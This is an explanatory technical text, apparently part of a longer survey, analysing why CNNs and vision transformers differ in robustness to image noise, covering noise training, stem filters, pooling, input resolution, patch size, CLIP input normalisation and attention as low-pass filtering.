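DeiT's augmentations don't add Gaussian noise to the whole image. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 with such noise. They left half of each batch clean, added Gaussian noise to the other half, clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1, and trained with the correct labels. They report that this method beat almost all earlier ways of improving ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

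The noise level was crucial. Rusak and colleagues tried nine values of σ, modelled on those in ImageNet-C, and found that a single fixed value worked better than a mixture. The choice of noise level may explain why earlier attempts had disappointing results. One group had used far stronger noise, and another had trained a different CNN from scratch with noise of random strength added to every image.

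Their second method trains a small generator network to produce the noise that most increases the classifier's errors, while training the classifier to reduce those errors. The generator transforms Gaussian random numbers separately for each pixel, so the noise stays independent from pixel to pixel. The method then scales the noise to a fixed total size. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions, to keep the classifier robust to that noise too. At intervals, the method starts training a new generator from scratch, in case the old one has stopped finding weaknesses.

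This improved ResNet-50 further. Rusak and colleagues found equivalent results on the corruptions that aren't noise, so the network had not merely learned to recognise the test's own noise. Their experiments show how much training can improve one fixed architecture, but they did not train a ViT the same way, so it remains unclear from their work whether training on noise would remove the difference between the families or help both equally.

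Other training methods can also have effects larger than the three-point lead of the transformers in Bai and colleagues' best-matched pairs. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports an mCE of 28.3 for a CNN, compared with 45.7 for the best earlier result. (The "noise" in the title is mainly augmentation and randomly switching off parts of the network, not pixel noise.) Paul and Chen's ViT-L/16 had an mCE of 45.5 two years later. The Noisy Student CNN was also large and trained on many extra images, so its low mCE doesn't measure the effect of augmentation alone. But it shows that a CNN with enough data and the right training could be far more robust than a ViT without them.

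### Learning from images that are almost pure noise

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied what networks learn from training images that are nearly all noise, in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They used multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks with neither convolutions nor attention, and three sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters and items of clothing. In the main experiments, they gave each pixel in the training images a probability p of being replaced by a random value, and kept the labels correct. At p = 0.8, a person can hardly recognise the training images, but the networks still labelled at least about 70% of clean test images correctly on all three sets.

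They also studied an additive version, where the noisy image is (1 − p)x + pξ and ξ is random noise. Unlike ordinary additive noise, this fades the picture as the noise grows. If ξ has the same variance as the picture, the signal-to-noise ratio is ((1 − p)/p)². At p = 0.9 that is 1/81, or about −19 dB, much lower than the −3.6 dB in the earlier example of ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise.

Their explanation applies to very wide MLPs. In the limit of infinite width, training with a squared-error loss is equivalent to kernel regression, which scores a test image by its similarity to the training images. That similarity depends only on how well the pixels match, measured by (1/d) Σₖ xₖx′ₖ for two images with d pixels. When the training images are nearly pure noise, the match between a clean test image and a training image is the match without noise multiplied by ε = 1 − p, the share of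 the picture that survives, plus a random error of about 1/√d.

With N training images in C equal classes, there are N/C images per class. Adding up their contributions gives class i a score of approximately

constant + A·√(N/(Cd))·gᵢ + B·(εN/C)·(1/d) Σₖ xₖ(x̄ᵢₖ − x̄ₖ).

Here x is the test image, x̄ᵢ is the average clean training image of class i, x̄ is the average of all training images, and gᵢ is a standard normal random number. A and B depend on the network and the noise but not on the class. The last term is largest for the class whose average image best matches the test image, so the network behaves as a nearest-average (centroid) classifier with some random error. The network is not given the clean averages, but noise largely cancels when it combines thousands of images.

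The useful term grows with N/C, while the random term grows only with √(N/C). Their ratio is proportional to ε√(Nd/C), so four times as many training images can offset halving the surviving signal, ε. The rule holds for any number of layers and for many activation functions and kinds of noise, and it closely matched results from networks of ordinary width.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also added noise to the test images. On MNIST, the best amount of training noise was close to the amount in the test images, so training on the strongest noise available would be a mistake if the camera's noise is mild. Rusak and colleagues likewise found that σ needs careful tuning.

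Neural collapse also ends in a nearest-average rule, but it averages the final representations, after the network has learned useful features, whereas the rule here averages raw pixels. Averaging pixels works for digits, which are centred and of similar size, so the average "3" still looks like a 3. The average of a thousand beagle photographs is a brownish blur, and a rule based on such averages would do badly on ImageNet. CNNs and ViTs also compare images differently from MLPs, because they reuse the same filters or patch embedding at every position. We therefore can't infer from this result whether a CNN or a ViT would learn better from very noisy photographs.

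## How much noise gets through the first layers?

Unlike most of the matched comparisons, the survey by Kim and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise. They took pretrained models from timm, a public library of image networks, and identified four patterns in the more robust ones: larger stem filters, smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ViTs with supervised training instead of CLIP's. They trace all four to the first steps of processing. The evidence is good for average pooling and reasonable for smaller inputs. The case for larger ViT patches mostly disappears when we compare accuracies instead of ranks. CLIP-trained ViTs are indeed less robust, but the survey's explanation for this is doubtful.

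In the survey, Kim and colleagues added noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.44 to ImageNet photographs, a range from just above severity 3 of ImageNet-C to beyond severity 5. They also ran controlled experiments, training ResNets from scratch with one part changed at a time. These used five smaller datasets (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars) of 7,000 to 16,000 images each. The noise had σ between 0.1 and 0.22, and each result came from five runs. Only the test images had noise.

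### Change in rank

For their survey's main measure, Kim and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy images, then subtracted the first rank from the second. A negative number means that a model ranked higher on noisy images than on clean ones.

To justify this, they assume that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, A(σ) = p − ρσ, where p is the clean accuracy and ρ is the rate of loss. Two models then change places at

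σ* = (p₁ − p₂)/(ρ₁ − ρ₂).

At σ = 0.25, a model that starts at 80% clean accuracy and loses 40 points per unit of σ overtakes one that starts at 85% and loses 60. Each such crossing changes both models' ranks by one, so models with a small ρ gain places.

But the number of places a model gains also depends on its starting rank. A model in tenth place can gain at most nine places, while a low-ranked one can gain hundreds. The largest gain that Kim and colleagues report is 506 places, by a ViT-B/32 that rose from 1,075th to 569th even though its accuracy fell 16.5 points, from 74.9% to 58.4%. The ViT-B/16 with the same training lost about as much accuracy (16.9 points) and gained only 375 places, but it started 213 places higher and was still more accurate than the ViT-B/32 on noisy images.

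### Noise gain of a stem filter

A stem filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its window, Σₜ hₜxₜ. Noise adds Σₜ hₜηₜ to the result. The noise values are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(Σₜ hₜηₜ) = σ² Σₜ hₜ² = σ²‖h‖².

The squared norm ‖h‖² is the filter's noise gain. A k × k average has k² weights of 1/k² each, so its gain is k² × (1/k²)² = 1/k², and it reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/k. At σ = 0.1, a 7 × 7 average reduces it to 0.014 and a 16 × 16 average reduces it to 0.006.

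Kim and colleagues prove that the gain falls at least as fast as 1/k², up to a constant, for any family of filters that passes mainly low frequencies. Their condition is that the response at frequency r is at most (1 + βkr)^(−1−δ), for some positive β and δ. Because the noise is white, the noise gain is the average squared response over all frequencies. The number of wave patterns with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, which gives a bound proportional to

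∫ r(1 + βkr)^(−2−2δ) dr ≤ 1/(2δ(1 + 2δ)β²k²).

Doubling a filter's width halves the range of frequencies it passes in each direction, so it lets through a quarter of the noise.

Averaging can't remove the part of the error that is the same across the window. In a black area at σ = 0.1, clipping raises the mean by 0.04, and a 7 × 7 average leaves that shift unchanged while reducing the random part to less than 0.01. Averaging also leaves the shift towards grey under impulse noise unchanged. By contrast, Kim and colleagues show that in an area of even brightness, the variance of shot noise falls with filter size as it does for Gaussian noise.

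The result depends on the filters being low-pass. A 7 × 7 checkerboard filter, with weights alternating between +1/49 and −1/49, has the same noise gain as a 7 × 7 average. But it responds mainly to the finest detail, where a photograph has little power, so its output would be nearly all noise. Kim and colleagues checked the 1/k² rule by simulation and found a gain of 0.0039 for a 16 × 16 filter, as predicted. The simulated filters were plain averages, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that trained filters behave the same way.

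### Do trained filters resemble averages?

Some first-layer filters average over their window, but many don't. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reports that the first layer of a CNN trained on photographs tends to contain blobs of colour and striped edge detectors similar to Gabor filters. The blobs do average, while the edge detectors measure differences in brightness because their positive and negative weights largely cancel on an even surface. The low-frequency filters respond much more strongly than the high-frequency ones, probably because photographs have more power at low frequencies.

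*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (Heravi, Aghdam and Puig, 2015) plots the frequency response of seven first-layer filters in GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014. The filters passed high frequencies as well as low and middle ones, so the first layer's output was still noisy. Other CNNs in the paper also tended to learn filters that respond to most frequencies.

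Heravi and colleagues then smoothed the noisy images before giving them to the networks. The filter was a 3 × 3 weighted average with most of its weight in the centre. The squares of its weights sum to 0.41, so it removed 59% of the noise power. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on images whose clean versions it had labelled correctly. The original experiments used pixel values up to 255, and σ is converted here to the 0-to-1 scale.

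| σ | Small CIFAR-10 network | With smoothing | AlexNet | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 99.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| 0.04 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| 0.08 | 77.7 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.16 | 42.4 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 73.8 |

Smoothing helped under strong noise and did harm under weak noise. The harm was greatest on CIFAR-10, where the images are small and a three-pixel filter covers a larger part of the object. Some of the harm may have occurred because the networks were not trained on smoothed images. Still, the filter removes the same share of the noise in every row, and whether that helps depends on how much image detail it also removes.

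In a ViT, the filters also depend on the training method. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, 2025) shows the main patterns in the patch embeddings of ViTs trained with DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, and DeiT III, which is supervised. The DINOv2 embeddings appear to have more high-frequency patterns. This was a visual comparison without a noise test, but it suggests that patch size alone doesn't determine how much noise a patch embedding passes.

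Kim and colleagues report that larger stem filters consistently improved robustness, but their controlled experiments include a counterexample. Two of the ResNet-50s they tested use average pooling throughout and differ mainly in the stem, where one has the usual 7 × 7 filters and the other has three layers of 3 × 3 filters. The network with small filters was more accurate on noisy test images in all five collections, by 0.7 to 8.6 points. It was also more accurate on clean images, and it lost less accuracy to noise in four of the five collections. Three stacked layers can draw on an 11 × 11 area of the image, so the size of that area may matter more than the size of any one filter.

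### Comparing the noise with the signal that survives

Multiplying all the weights of a filter by ten multiplies its noise gain by 100, but it does the same to the power of the picture. A normalisation layer would then undo the change. The useful quantity is the ratio of the two after filtering:

SNR = hᵀΣh / (σ²‖h‖²),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean pixel values in the window. For a filter of fixed norm, this ratio is highest when h points along the direction in which clean patches vary most.

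*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) measured these directions for 16 × 16 colour patches from ImageNet. Each patch has 768 values and therefore 768 directions, but one direction holds 71% of the variance and eight hold 90%. The leading direction is almost certainly close to the patch's overall brightness, which an average measures. White noise has the same variance, σ², in every direction. The table combines these shares with a pixel standard deviation of 0.25 and ignores clipping.

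| Directions | Average clean variance | SNR at σ = 0.1 | SNR at σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 3,400 | 240 |
| 2nd to 8th | 1.3 | 130 | 9 |
| 9th to 768th | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

Even at σ = 0.38, the image variance along the first direction is 240 times the noise variance. A stem that passed only the first eight directions would remove 99% of the noise variance and 10% of the image variance. But that 10% contains the fine texture, which may distinguish one dog breed from another. Variance measures how much patches differ along a direction, and a direction can have a high SNR without helping to tell classes apart.

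A stem has to discard information only if it outputs fewer values than it receives. ResNet-50's stem turns 150,528 input values into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 filter outputs, so it need not lose any information, including information about the noise. ViT-B produces 768 numbers per patch, whatever the patch size. An 8 × 8 patch has 192 values and a 16 × 16 patch has 768, so both can pass through intact. A 32 × 32 patch has 3,072 values, so its embedding must discard at least three-quarters of the input directions. This removes noise if those directions are mostly noise, but it also removes any useful detail in them. Smaller patches can let all the noise through, but later layers, including attention, may still average it away.

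Liang and colleagues measured a patch embedding's gain along each direction uᵢ to find out which directions it keeps. The gain is gᵢ = ‖Wuᵢ‖², where W is the embedding matrix. The SNR of the whole embedding is Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ / (σ² Σᵢ gᵢ), where λᵢ is the clean variance along uᵢ. If all the gains were equal, the SNR would be the same as in the pixels.

The networks were diffusion transformers, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps. One version learned to predict the clean image, and another with the same design learned to predict the difference between the clean image and the noise. In the first version, the leading 64 directions received 61.5% of the total gain and the last 64 received 0.04%. In the second, they received 10.0% and 7.0%, close to the 8.3% that an even split would give. The second version has to reproduce the noise in its output, so its first layer can't discard the noise.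 Linear classifiers could also identify the classes much more easily from the first version's internal vectors.

A patch embedding can therefore learn to filter noise well, but only if filtering helps with the training task. Training a classifier on clean photographs does little to encourage this, apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help with the task. Measuring gᵢ in ordinary ViTs and the equivalent in ResNets would show whether the more robust networks in Kim and colleagues' survey have stems that filter noise better.

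### Average pooling and max pooling

After its stem, ResNet-50 applies max pooling to 3 × 3 windows. Suppose a window holds n values, each with independent noise of standard deviation τ. Their average has the correct mean, and its error has variance

(1/n²) × nτ² = τ²/n.

The maximum behaves differently because noise can raise its average. Let S₁ be the largest clean value and η₁ the noise added to it. The maximum of the noisy values is at least S₁ + η₁, whose mean is S₁, so the average output can't be below the clean maximum. It is higher whenever noise can make another value the largest. If all n clean values are equal, the bias is τ times the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, which is 1.03τ for four values, 1.49τ for nine and 2.12τ for 36.

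If one value is far above the rest, noise never changes which value is largest, so max pooling passes on that single noisy value with no bias and a variance of τ². The bias therefore raises flat areas more than strong responses. For example, if one window has nine clean values of 0 and another has one value of 3τ and eight zeros, their clean maxima differ by 3τ. With noise, their average outputs are about 1.5τ and 3.05τ, so the difference falls to about 1.6τ.

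Max pooling adds to the offset from ReLU. A unit with a clean input of 0 has an average output of 0.4τ after ReLU, and average pooling leaves that unchanged. Max pooling over nine such units raises it to about 1.5τ. Max pooling in a CNN can therefore also turn zero-mean pixel noise into the kind of systematic shift that Bao and colleagues' theorem requires.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem. On aircraft, test accuracy under noise rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50-D, which has three layers of 3 × 3 filters, and added a third option that always keeps the value at one fixed position in the window. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images.

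| Images | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noisy, fixed position | Noisy, max | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3 | 84.8 | 45.2 | 47.8 | 53.6 |
| Everyday objects | 80.5 | 81.6 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| Aircraft | 68.8 | 69.6 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Birds | 67.3 | 65.9 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
| Cars | 84.8 | 83.2 | 51.6 | 54.8 | 55.3 |

Average pooling gave the best result under noise in every row and lost at most 1.6 points on clean images. The gain under noise ranged from 13.3 points on aircraft to 0.5 on cars, though the gain on cars is within the variation between runs. Using average pooling in the later downsampling steps too made little further difference, so most of the benefit comes from the stem.

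Kim and colleagues compare the methods by mean squared error, which doesn't fully predict their ranking. For nine equal values, the error is 0.11τ² for the average, τ² for a fixed position and 2.56τ² for the maximum. Max pooling still did better than the fixed position on four of the five collections, probably because most of its error is bias. Subtracting the squared bias, (1.485τ)², leaves a variance of 0.36τ². Ordering the methods by variance gives average, maximum, fixed position, which matches most of the table. Later layers may tolerate a fairly steady offset better than random variation.

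Pooling also affects the signal. In the example with a single strong response of 3τ, average pooling reduces the clean difference between the windows to 0.33τ, equal to the standard deviation of the remaining noise. Max pooling leaves a difference of 1.6τ, about twice the typical noise. Max pooling is therefore better at preserving an isolated response, while average pooling is better when a response covers most of the window. The experiments suggest that responses covering most of the window matter more in these networks, or that training adapts the filters to suit the pooling.

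The formula also overstates the benefit in a real ResNet, where neighbouring 7 × 7 windows share 35 of their 49 pixel positions. If the stem filters were plain averages with no ReLU after them, pooling nine of their outputs would leave 56% of the noise variance, not 11%. A larger stem filter and average pooling partly average over the same pixels, so their benefits don't simply multiply.

### Input resolution

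Shrinking a noisy image by averaging s × s blocks divides the noise variance by s². Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for any low-pass filter whose width grows in proportion to s. In their controlled experiments with inputs from 224 to 896 pixels on each side, ResNet-50 was more robust with smaller inputs.

This mechanism affects only noise that is already in the image before resizing. Preparing a 500 × 375 photograph, a common size in ImageNet, for a 224-pixel network typically shrinks the shorter side to about 250 pixels, which would divide the noise variance by about 2.25. A 384-pixel network needs almost no shrinking, so nearly all the noise stays. If the noise is added after resizing, both networks get the full σ per pixel, and the larger image has more pixels to average over.

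For each type of pre-training, the table compares ViT-B models at two input sizes. Each entry gives percentage accuracy on clean and noisy ImageNet photographs, with the drop in brackets. The supervised models use AugReg, a training recipe with strong augmentation and regularisation. The CLIP models were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, and then fine-tuned on labelled images.

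| Pre-training | Patch size | 224-pixel input | 384-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 16 | 79.2 → 62.2 (16.9) | 81.1 → 60.2 (20.9) |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 32 | 74.9 → 58.4 (16.5) | 78.8 → 59.7 (19.1) |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 16 | 84.5 → 71.2 (13.3) | 86.0 → 70.9 (15.1) |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 32 | 80.7 → 65.3 (15.4) | 83.4 → 63.7 (19.6) |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 16 | 86.2 → 71.2 (14.9) | 87.2 → 70.4 (16.8) |
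| CLIP, LAION-2B | 32 | 83.3 → 65.6 (17.7) | 85.4 → 65.6 (19.8) |

The larger input gives better clean accuracy in every row but also loses more accuracy to noise. With three more pairs of CLIP models included, the 384-pixel version lost more in eight of nine pairs. On the noisy images, it was less accurate in six pairs, more accurate in two and practically level in one. Smaller inputs therefore reduce the loss from noise, but noisy accuracy never differs by more than two points in these pairs. At these noise levels, much of the extra detail in a larger image is weaker than the noise, so losing it lowers accuracy only slightly. Under weak noise, the larger input should be more accurate, as it is on clean images.

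### Patch size

Kim and colleagues' results show ViT-B losing more accuracy to noise with larger patches. With AugReg pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 224-pixel input, the loss was 12.3 points with 8 × 8 patches, 13.3 with 16 × 16 and 15.4 with 32 × 32. Larger patches would let through less noise if the patch embedding averaged its pixels. Kim and colleagues count larger patches as larger stem filters and recommend a ViT-B/32 as an example of robust design, but their accuracies don't support that recommendation.

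The ranks suggest the opposite, since the 16 × 16 model rose 65 places, from 257th to 192nd, while the 32 × 32 model rose 327, from 719th to 392nd. On noisy images, the recommended 32 × 32 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the 16 × 16 model. Its main advantage is speed, because it processes a quarter as many patches.

The result is less clear with other pre-training. In nine pairs of ViT-B models with the same pre-training and input size, the model with 32 × 32 patches lost more accuracy than the one with 16 × 16 patches in five pairs and less in four, but it was less accurate on noisy images in all nine. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* also reports that smaller patches improved average accuracy across ImageNet-C's corruptions when the pre-training set was large. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, Paul and Chen found almost no difference between the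 two patch sizes in ViT-B, and a 5.5-point advantage for the smaller patches in ViT-L.

A 32-pixel patch spans a twelfth of the width of a 384-pixel image, and a 16-pixel patch spans a fourteenth of the width of a 224-pixel image, so the two cover a similar share of the scene. The larger patch has four times as many pixels to average, so noise should affect it no more than the smaller one, whether the noise is added before or after resizing. But in the table above, the models with 32-pixel patches were less accurate on noisy images with all three kinds of pre-training, by 2.6 to 7.5 points.

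Large patches may still help in other designs. For instance, Wang and colleagues' redesigned CNN had a better corruption average with a 16 × 16 patch stem. But a 16 × 16 patch embedding in a ViT has 768 filters, which can preserve the whole patch, and the simple average used in the noise calculation is only one filter it could learn.

### Input scaling in CLIP

Models normalise their input with different constants. Many supervised ViTs use the Inception constants and divide by 0.5. CLIP divides the red, green and blue channels by 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276, so the same pixel noise is nearly twice as large when it enters the network as in those ViTs.

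Kim and colleagues argue that this makes CLIP's ViTs more vulnerable. If a change of length d in the scaled input changes the network's output by at most Ld, then a change of length ‖η‖ in the pixels changes the output by at most L‖η‖/s, where s is the smallest of the three divisors. With the same L, the bound for CLIP is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times as large as for a network whose smallest divisor is 0.5.

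To test this, they fine-tuned pretrained ViT-B/16 models on the pet photographs with three sets of constants. The table gives percentage accuracy on noisy test images.

| Pre-trained weights | Inception (divide by 0.5) | OpenAI's CLIP (about 0.27) | ImageNet (about 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 77.3 | 70.2 | 58.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
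| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

Changing CLIP's constants to Inception's clearly helps. The LAION-2B model gains 21.6 points, the largest gain Kim and colleagues report for any of their design changes. Clean accuracy also rises slightly for both CLIP models.

The sensitivity bound is a poor explanation, however, because the choice of constants doesn't affect the ratio of picture to noise. A network can also exactly cancel a change in the constants. If the divisor doubles, doubling the patch embedding's weights gives the same output for every image, and adjusting the position vectors can offset any change in the subtracted constant. So for every network with one set of constants, there is an equally robust one with the other set. The bound doesn't reflect this because it holds L fixed, although L would change with the weights. It also describes the worst possible change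 to an image, which random noise is very unlikely to resemble.

The supervised models are further evidence against the bound. It applies equally to them, yet they lose at most one point when switched from Inception's constants to OpenAI's. They also remain far ahead of CLIP when all the models use Inception's constants, so most of the difference between the two kinds of training must come from something else.

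Kim and colleagues looked for other causes by replacing parts of CLIP's ViT with the corresponding weights from a supervised ViT and then fine-tuning the result. With ImageNet constants, the unmodified CLIP model had 58.4% accuracy on noisy pets. Replacing one of the twelve blocks gave between 18.8% and 60.8%, and the best replacement of a single weight matrix gave 63.8%. They conclude that the weights don't account for the vulnerability. (They compare these figures with 70.2% for Inception constants, but their main results give that figure for OpenAI's constants and 77.3% for Inception's.)

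This test can't rule out the weights as a cause. Separately trained networks represent the same feature by different combinations of numbers, so a block from one can't correctly process the vectors produced by the other. Replacing the second block lowered accuracy on clean pet images to 40.7%, which suggests that the replacement damaged the network and fine-tuning did not repair it. That damage could easily hide any benefit from more robust weights.

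They also tested the extra LayerNorm that CLIP's ViTs apply just before the first block. In ViTs trained from scratch on ImageNet, adding it raised top-5 accuracy on noisy images from 69.0% to 76.1%, so the extra layer isn't the cause of the vulnerability. It may help explain why the constants matter, though, because it rescales the sum of the patch content and the position vector. Switching CLIP to Inception's constants roughly halves the patch content, both picture and noise, while the position vector stays the same size. Noise then makes up a smaller part of the rescaled vector, and fine-tuning can adapt the later layers to the weaker picture.

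This explanation is untested, but an experiment could separate it from the effect of the constants themselves. Someone could switch CLIP to Inception's constants and multiply its patch weights by the factor that cancels the change, so that the network starts fine-tuning with the same function as before. If the gain in robustness disappeared, its cause would be the weaker patch content during fine-tuning, not the lower bound on sensitivity.

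## Does self-attention remove noise that convolution amplifies?

The stem determines how much noise enters a network, but later layers can still reduce or amplify it. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, argue that self-attention is a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual variation across the image and weakens rapid variation, while convolution is a high-pass filter. White noise has most of its power at high frequencies, so this difference would favour vision transformers.

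Self-attention does average over tokens, and ViTs lose less accuracy than ResNets to high-frequency noise, but the averaging is probably not the main reason. A ViT with a convolutional stem is about as sensitive to high-frequency adversarial changes as a CNN, even though it keeps all its attention blocks. In CNNs, low-pass filtering also improves accuracy under Gaussian noise far less than training on noise does.

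### Attention as averaging

Each attention output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, with positive weights. Take one entry of these vectors, and suppose it equals vⱼ for token j on the clean image. Noise adds εⱼ, independent from token to token, with standard deviation τ. The output for token i is then

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼεⱼ,

and the noise in it has variance τ² Σⱼ aᵢⱼ². With n equal weights, this is τ²/n, the same as for average pooling. The table gives the result for other sets of weights on ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens.

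| Attention weights | Σⱼ aᵢⱼ² | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 196 tokens | 0.005 | 0.07τ |
| Equal on 10 tokens | 0.10 | 0.32τ |
| Half on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.50τ |
| 90% on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.81 | 0.90τ |

An attention head that puts most of its weight on one token removes very little noise, because it does little averaging. Treating the noise as independent across tokens is reasonable in the first block, because neighbouring patches share no pixels. After that block, the tokens share some noise, so averaging removes less of it.

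Averaging can weaken the signal as well as the noise. Suppose a beagle covers 10 of the 196 patches, and their tokens have a value of s while the others have 0. One beagle token has a signal-to-noise ratio of s/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging all 196 tokens lowers the ratio to 0.7s/τ, because the signal shrinks more than the noise. Averaging only the ten beagle tokens raises it to 3.2s/τ. Attention is therefore most useful against noise when it mainly averages tokens that share the same signal.

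A convolution can average too, but its weights can also be negative. A filter with weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) leaves a uniform region unchanged and shrinks an alternating light-dark pattern to a third of its amplitude. A filter with weights (−½, 1, −½) reduces the uniform region to zero and doubles the amplitude of the alternating pattern. So the claim that "convolution is a high-pass filter" can only describe how trained CNNs tend to behave.

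Park and Kim have some evidence that the number of tokens in the average matters. They restricted a ViT's attention to small neighbourhoods and trained it on CIFAR-100. Neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 gave similar accuracy on clean images, but the 5 × 5 neighbourhoods were significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C.

### The low-pass theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, whatever the queries and keys. They split the token values into their average and a remainder, which they count as high-frequency. Under their unusual definition, a matrix is low-pass if applying it repeatedly makes the remainder vanish relative to the average.

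If two tokens each put 0.9 of their attention weight on themselves and 0.1 on the other, every pass multiplies the difference between them by 0.8, leaving 7% of it after twelve passes. The proof also holds when each layer has a different attention matrix.

The theorem doesn't imply that attention removes noise. Suppose four tokens have values (1, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 is noise. Tokens 1 and 2 put nearly all their weight on token 1, and tokens 3 and 4 put nearly all theirs on token 2. The first pass gives about (1, 1, 0, 0), which varies more than the input. The second gives about (1, 1, 1, 1), which is smooth because the noise has spread to every token at nearly full strength.

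Wang, Zheng and colleagues also derive a limit on how much variation can remain after a single attention layer. It depends on α, the largest absolute attention score before the softmax:

variation after ≤ √(n·e^(2α)/(e^(2α) + n − 1)) × ‖W_V‖ × variation before,

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values. For 197 tokens and α = 1, the square root is 2.7, so the formula guarantees a reduction only if ‖W_V‖ is below 0.37. Actual layers may smooth much more than this, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

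The study that proposed AttnScale tried to explain why very deep ViTs stop improving. AttnScale, one of its two remedies, lets each head learn to amplify the part of its attention matrix that differs from a plain average. The two remedies raised DeiT's accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points, so smoothing lowers accuracy on clean images. Testing the same networks on noisy images would be a good check of Park and Kim's account. If smoothing protects ViTs from noise, undoing some of it should make them less robust.

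### Frequencies in the feature maps

Park and Kim took the Fourier transform of the feature maps after each layer of trained networks and compared the log amplitude at the highest frequency with that at zero frequency. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, attention layers nearly always lowered the high frequencies relative to zero frequency, except in the early layers, where they raised them. The MLPs between the attention layers raised the high frequencies again. A ResNet tended to amplify high frequencies.

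The variance across positions followed a similar pattern. Attention layers tended to reduce it, while convolutions and MLPs increased it, and it tended to grow with depth over the whole network. A transformer block contains both attention and an MLP, so its net effect depends on which is stronger.

An MLP processes each token separately, so it can't compare neighbours as an edge detector does. Its activation function can still create high frequencies. For example, applying ReLU to a wave cos θ gives

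1/π + ½cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ + …,

which includes a wave of twice the original frequency. The 1 × 1 convolutions in ResNet-50 also act on each position separately, so part of the "high-pass" behaviour of both designs may come from their activation functions.

These measurements describe features of clean images. An object's outline has high frequencies, and so does a feature that responds only to beagles. A layer that sharpens either one raises the high-frequency amplitude without amplifying any noise.

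### Noise in one frequency band

In a more direct test, Park and Kim added random noise to images one frequency band at a time, setting the noise's Fourier components outside each narrow band to zero. They trained their networks with DeiT-style augmentation for 300 epochs, so training differences are a smaller concern than with published checkpoints. The ResNet lost the most accuracy under high-frequency noise, while the ViT lost the most under low-frequency noise.

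Comparing the two networks at the same frequency is fair, because both receive the same noise. Comparing frequencies within one network is less fair, because the paper's formula doesn't rescale the noise after removing the other components. If the code doesn't either, the top tenth of the frequency range has 19 times the noise power of the bottom tenth, because it includes more wave patterns. That could explain much of ResNet's greater loss at high frequencies, but not the ViT's greater loss at low ones.

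An earlier paper, *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (Park and Kim, 2021), suggests that a CNN can get some of the same protection without attention. It adds a smoothing layer before each downsampling step, which limits large values and then averages each 2 × 2 neighbourhood. The averaging reduces independent noise and removes a pattern that alternates from one position to the next, but a wave at 0.3 of the highest frequency along one axis keeps 89% of its amplitude. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the smoothing layers reduced the significant damage done by high-frequency noise.

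Adversarial changes show a similar contrast between ViTs and CNNs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) computed an adversarial change for each image and network, then kept only its low-frequency or high-frequency part. The low-frequency part is the lowest 32 × 32 of the 224 × 224 components, and the high-frequency part is the highest 192 × 192. The table gives percentage accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.01 before filtering.

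| Network | Clean | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The networks in the first two rows both have twelve attention blocks and were pre-trained on the same data, but the second takes features from a ResNet instead of raw patches. Its accuracy on the high-frequency part is 26 points lower, close to that of the CNNs. T2T-ViT-24, which merges neighbouring tokens step by step before its main blocks, has similar accuracy. Attention in the later blocks doesn't protect a network whose early layers respond to fine detail.

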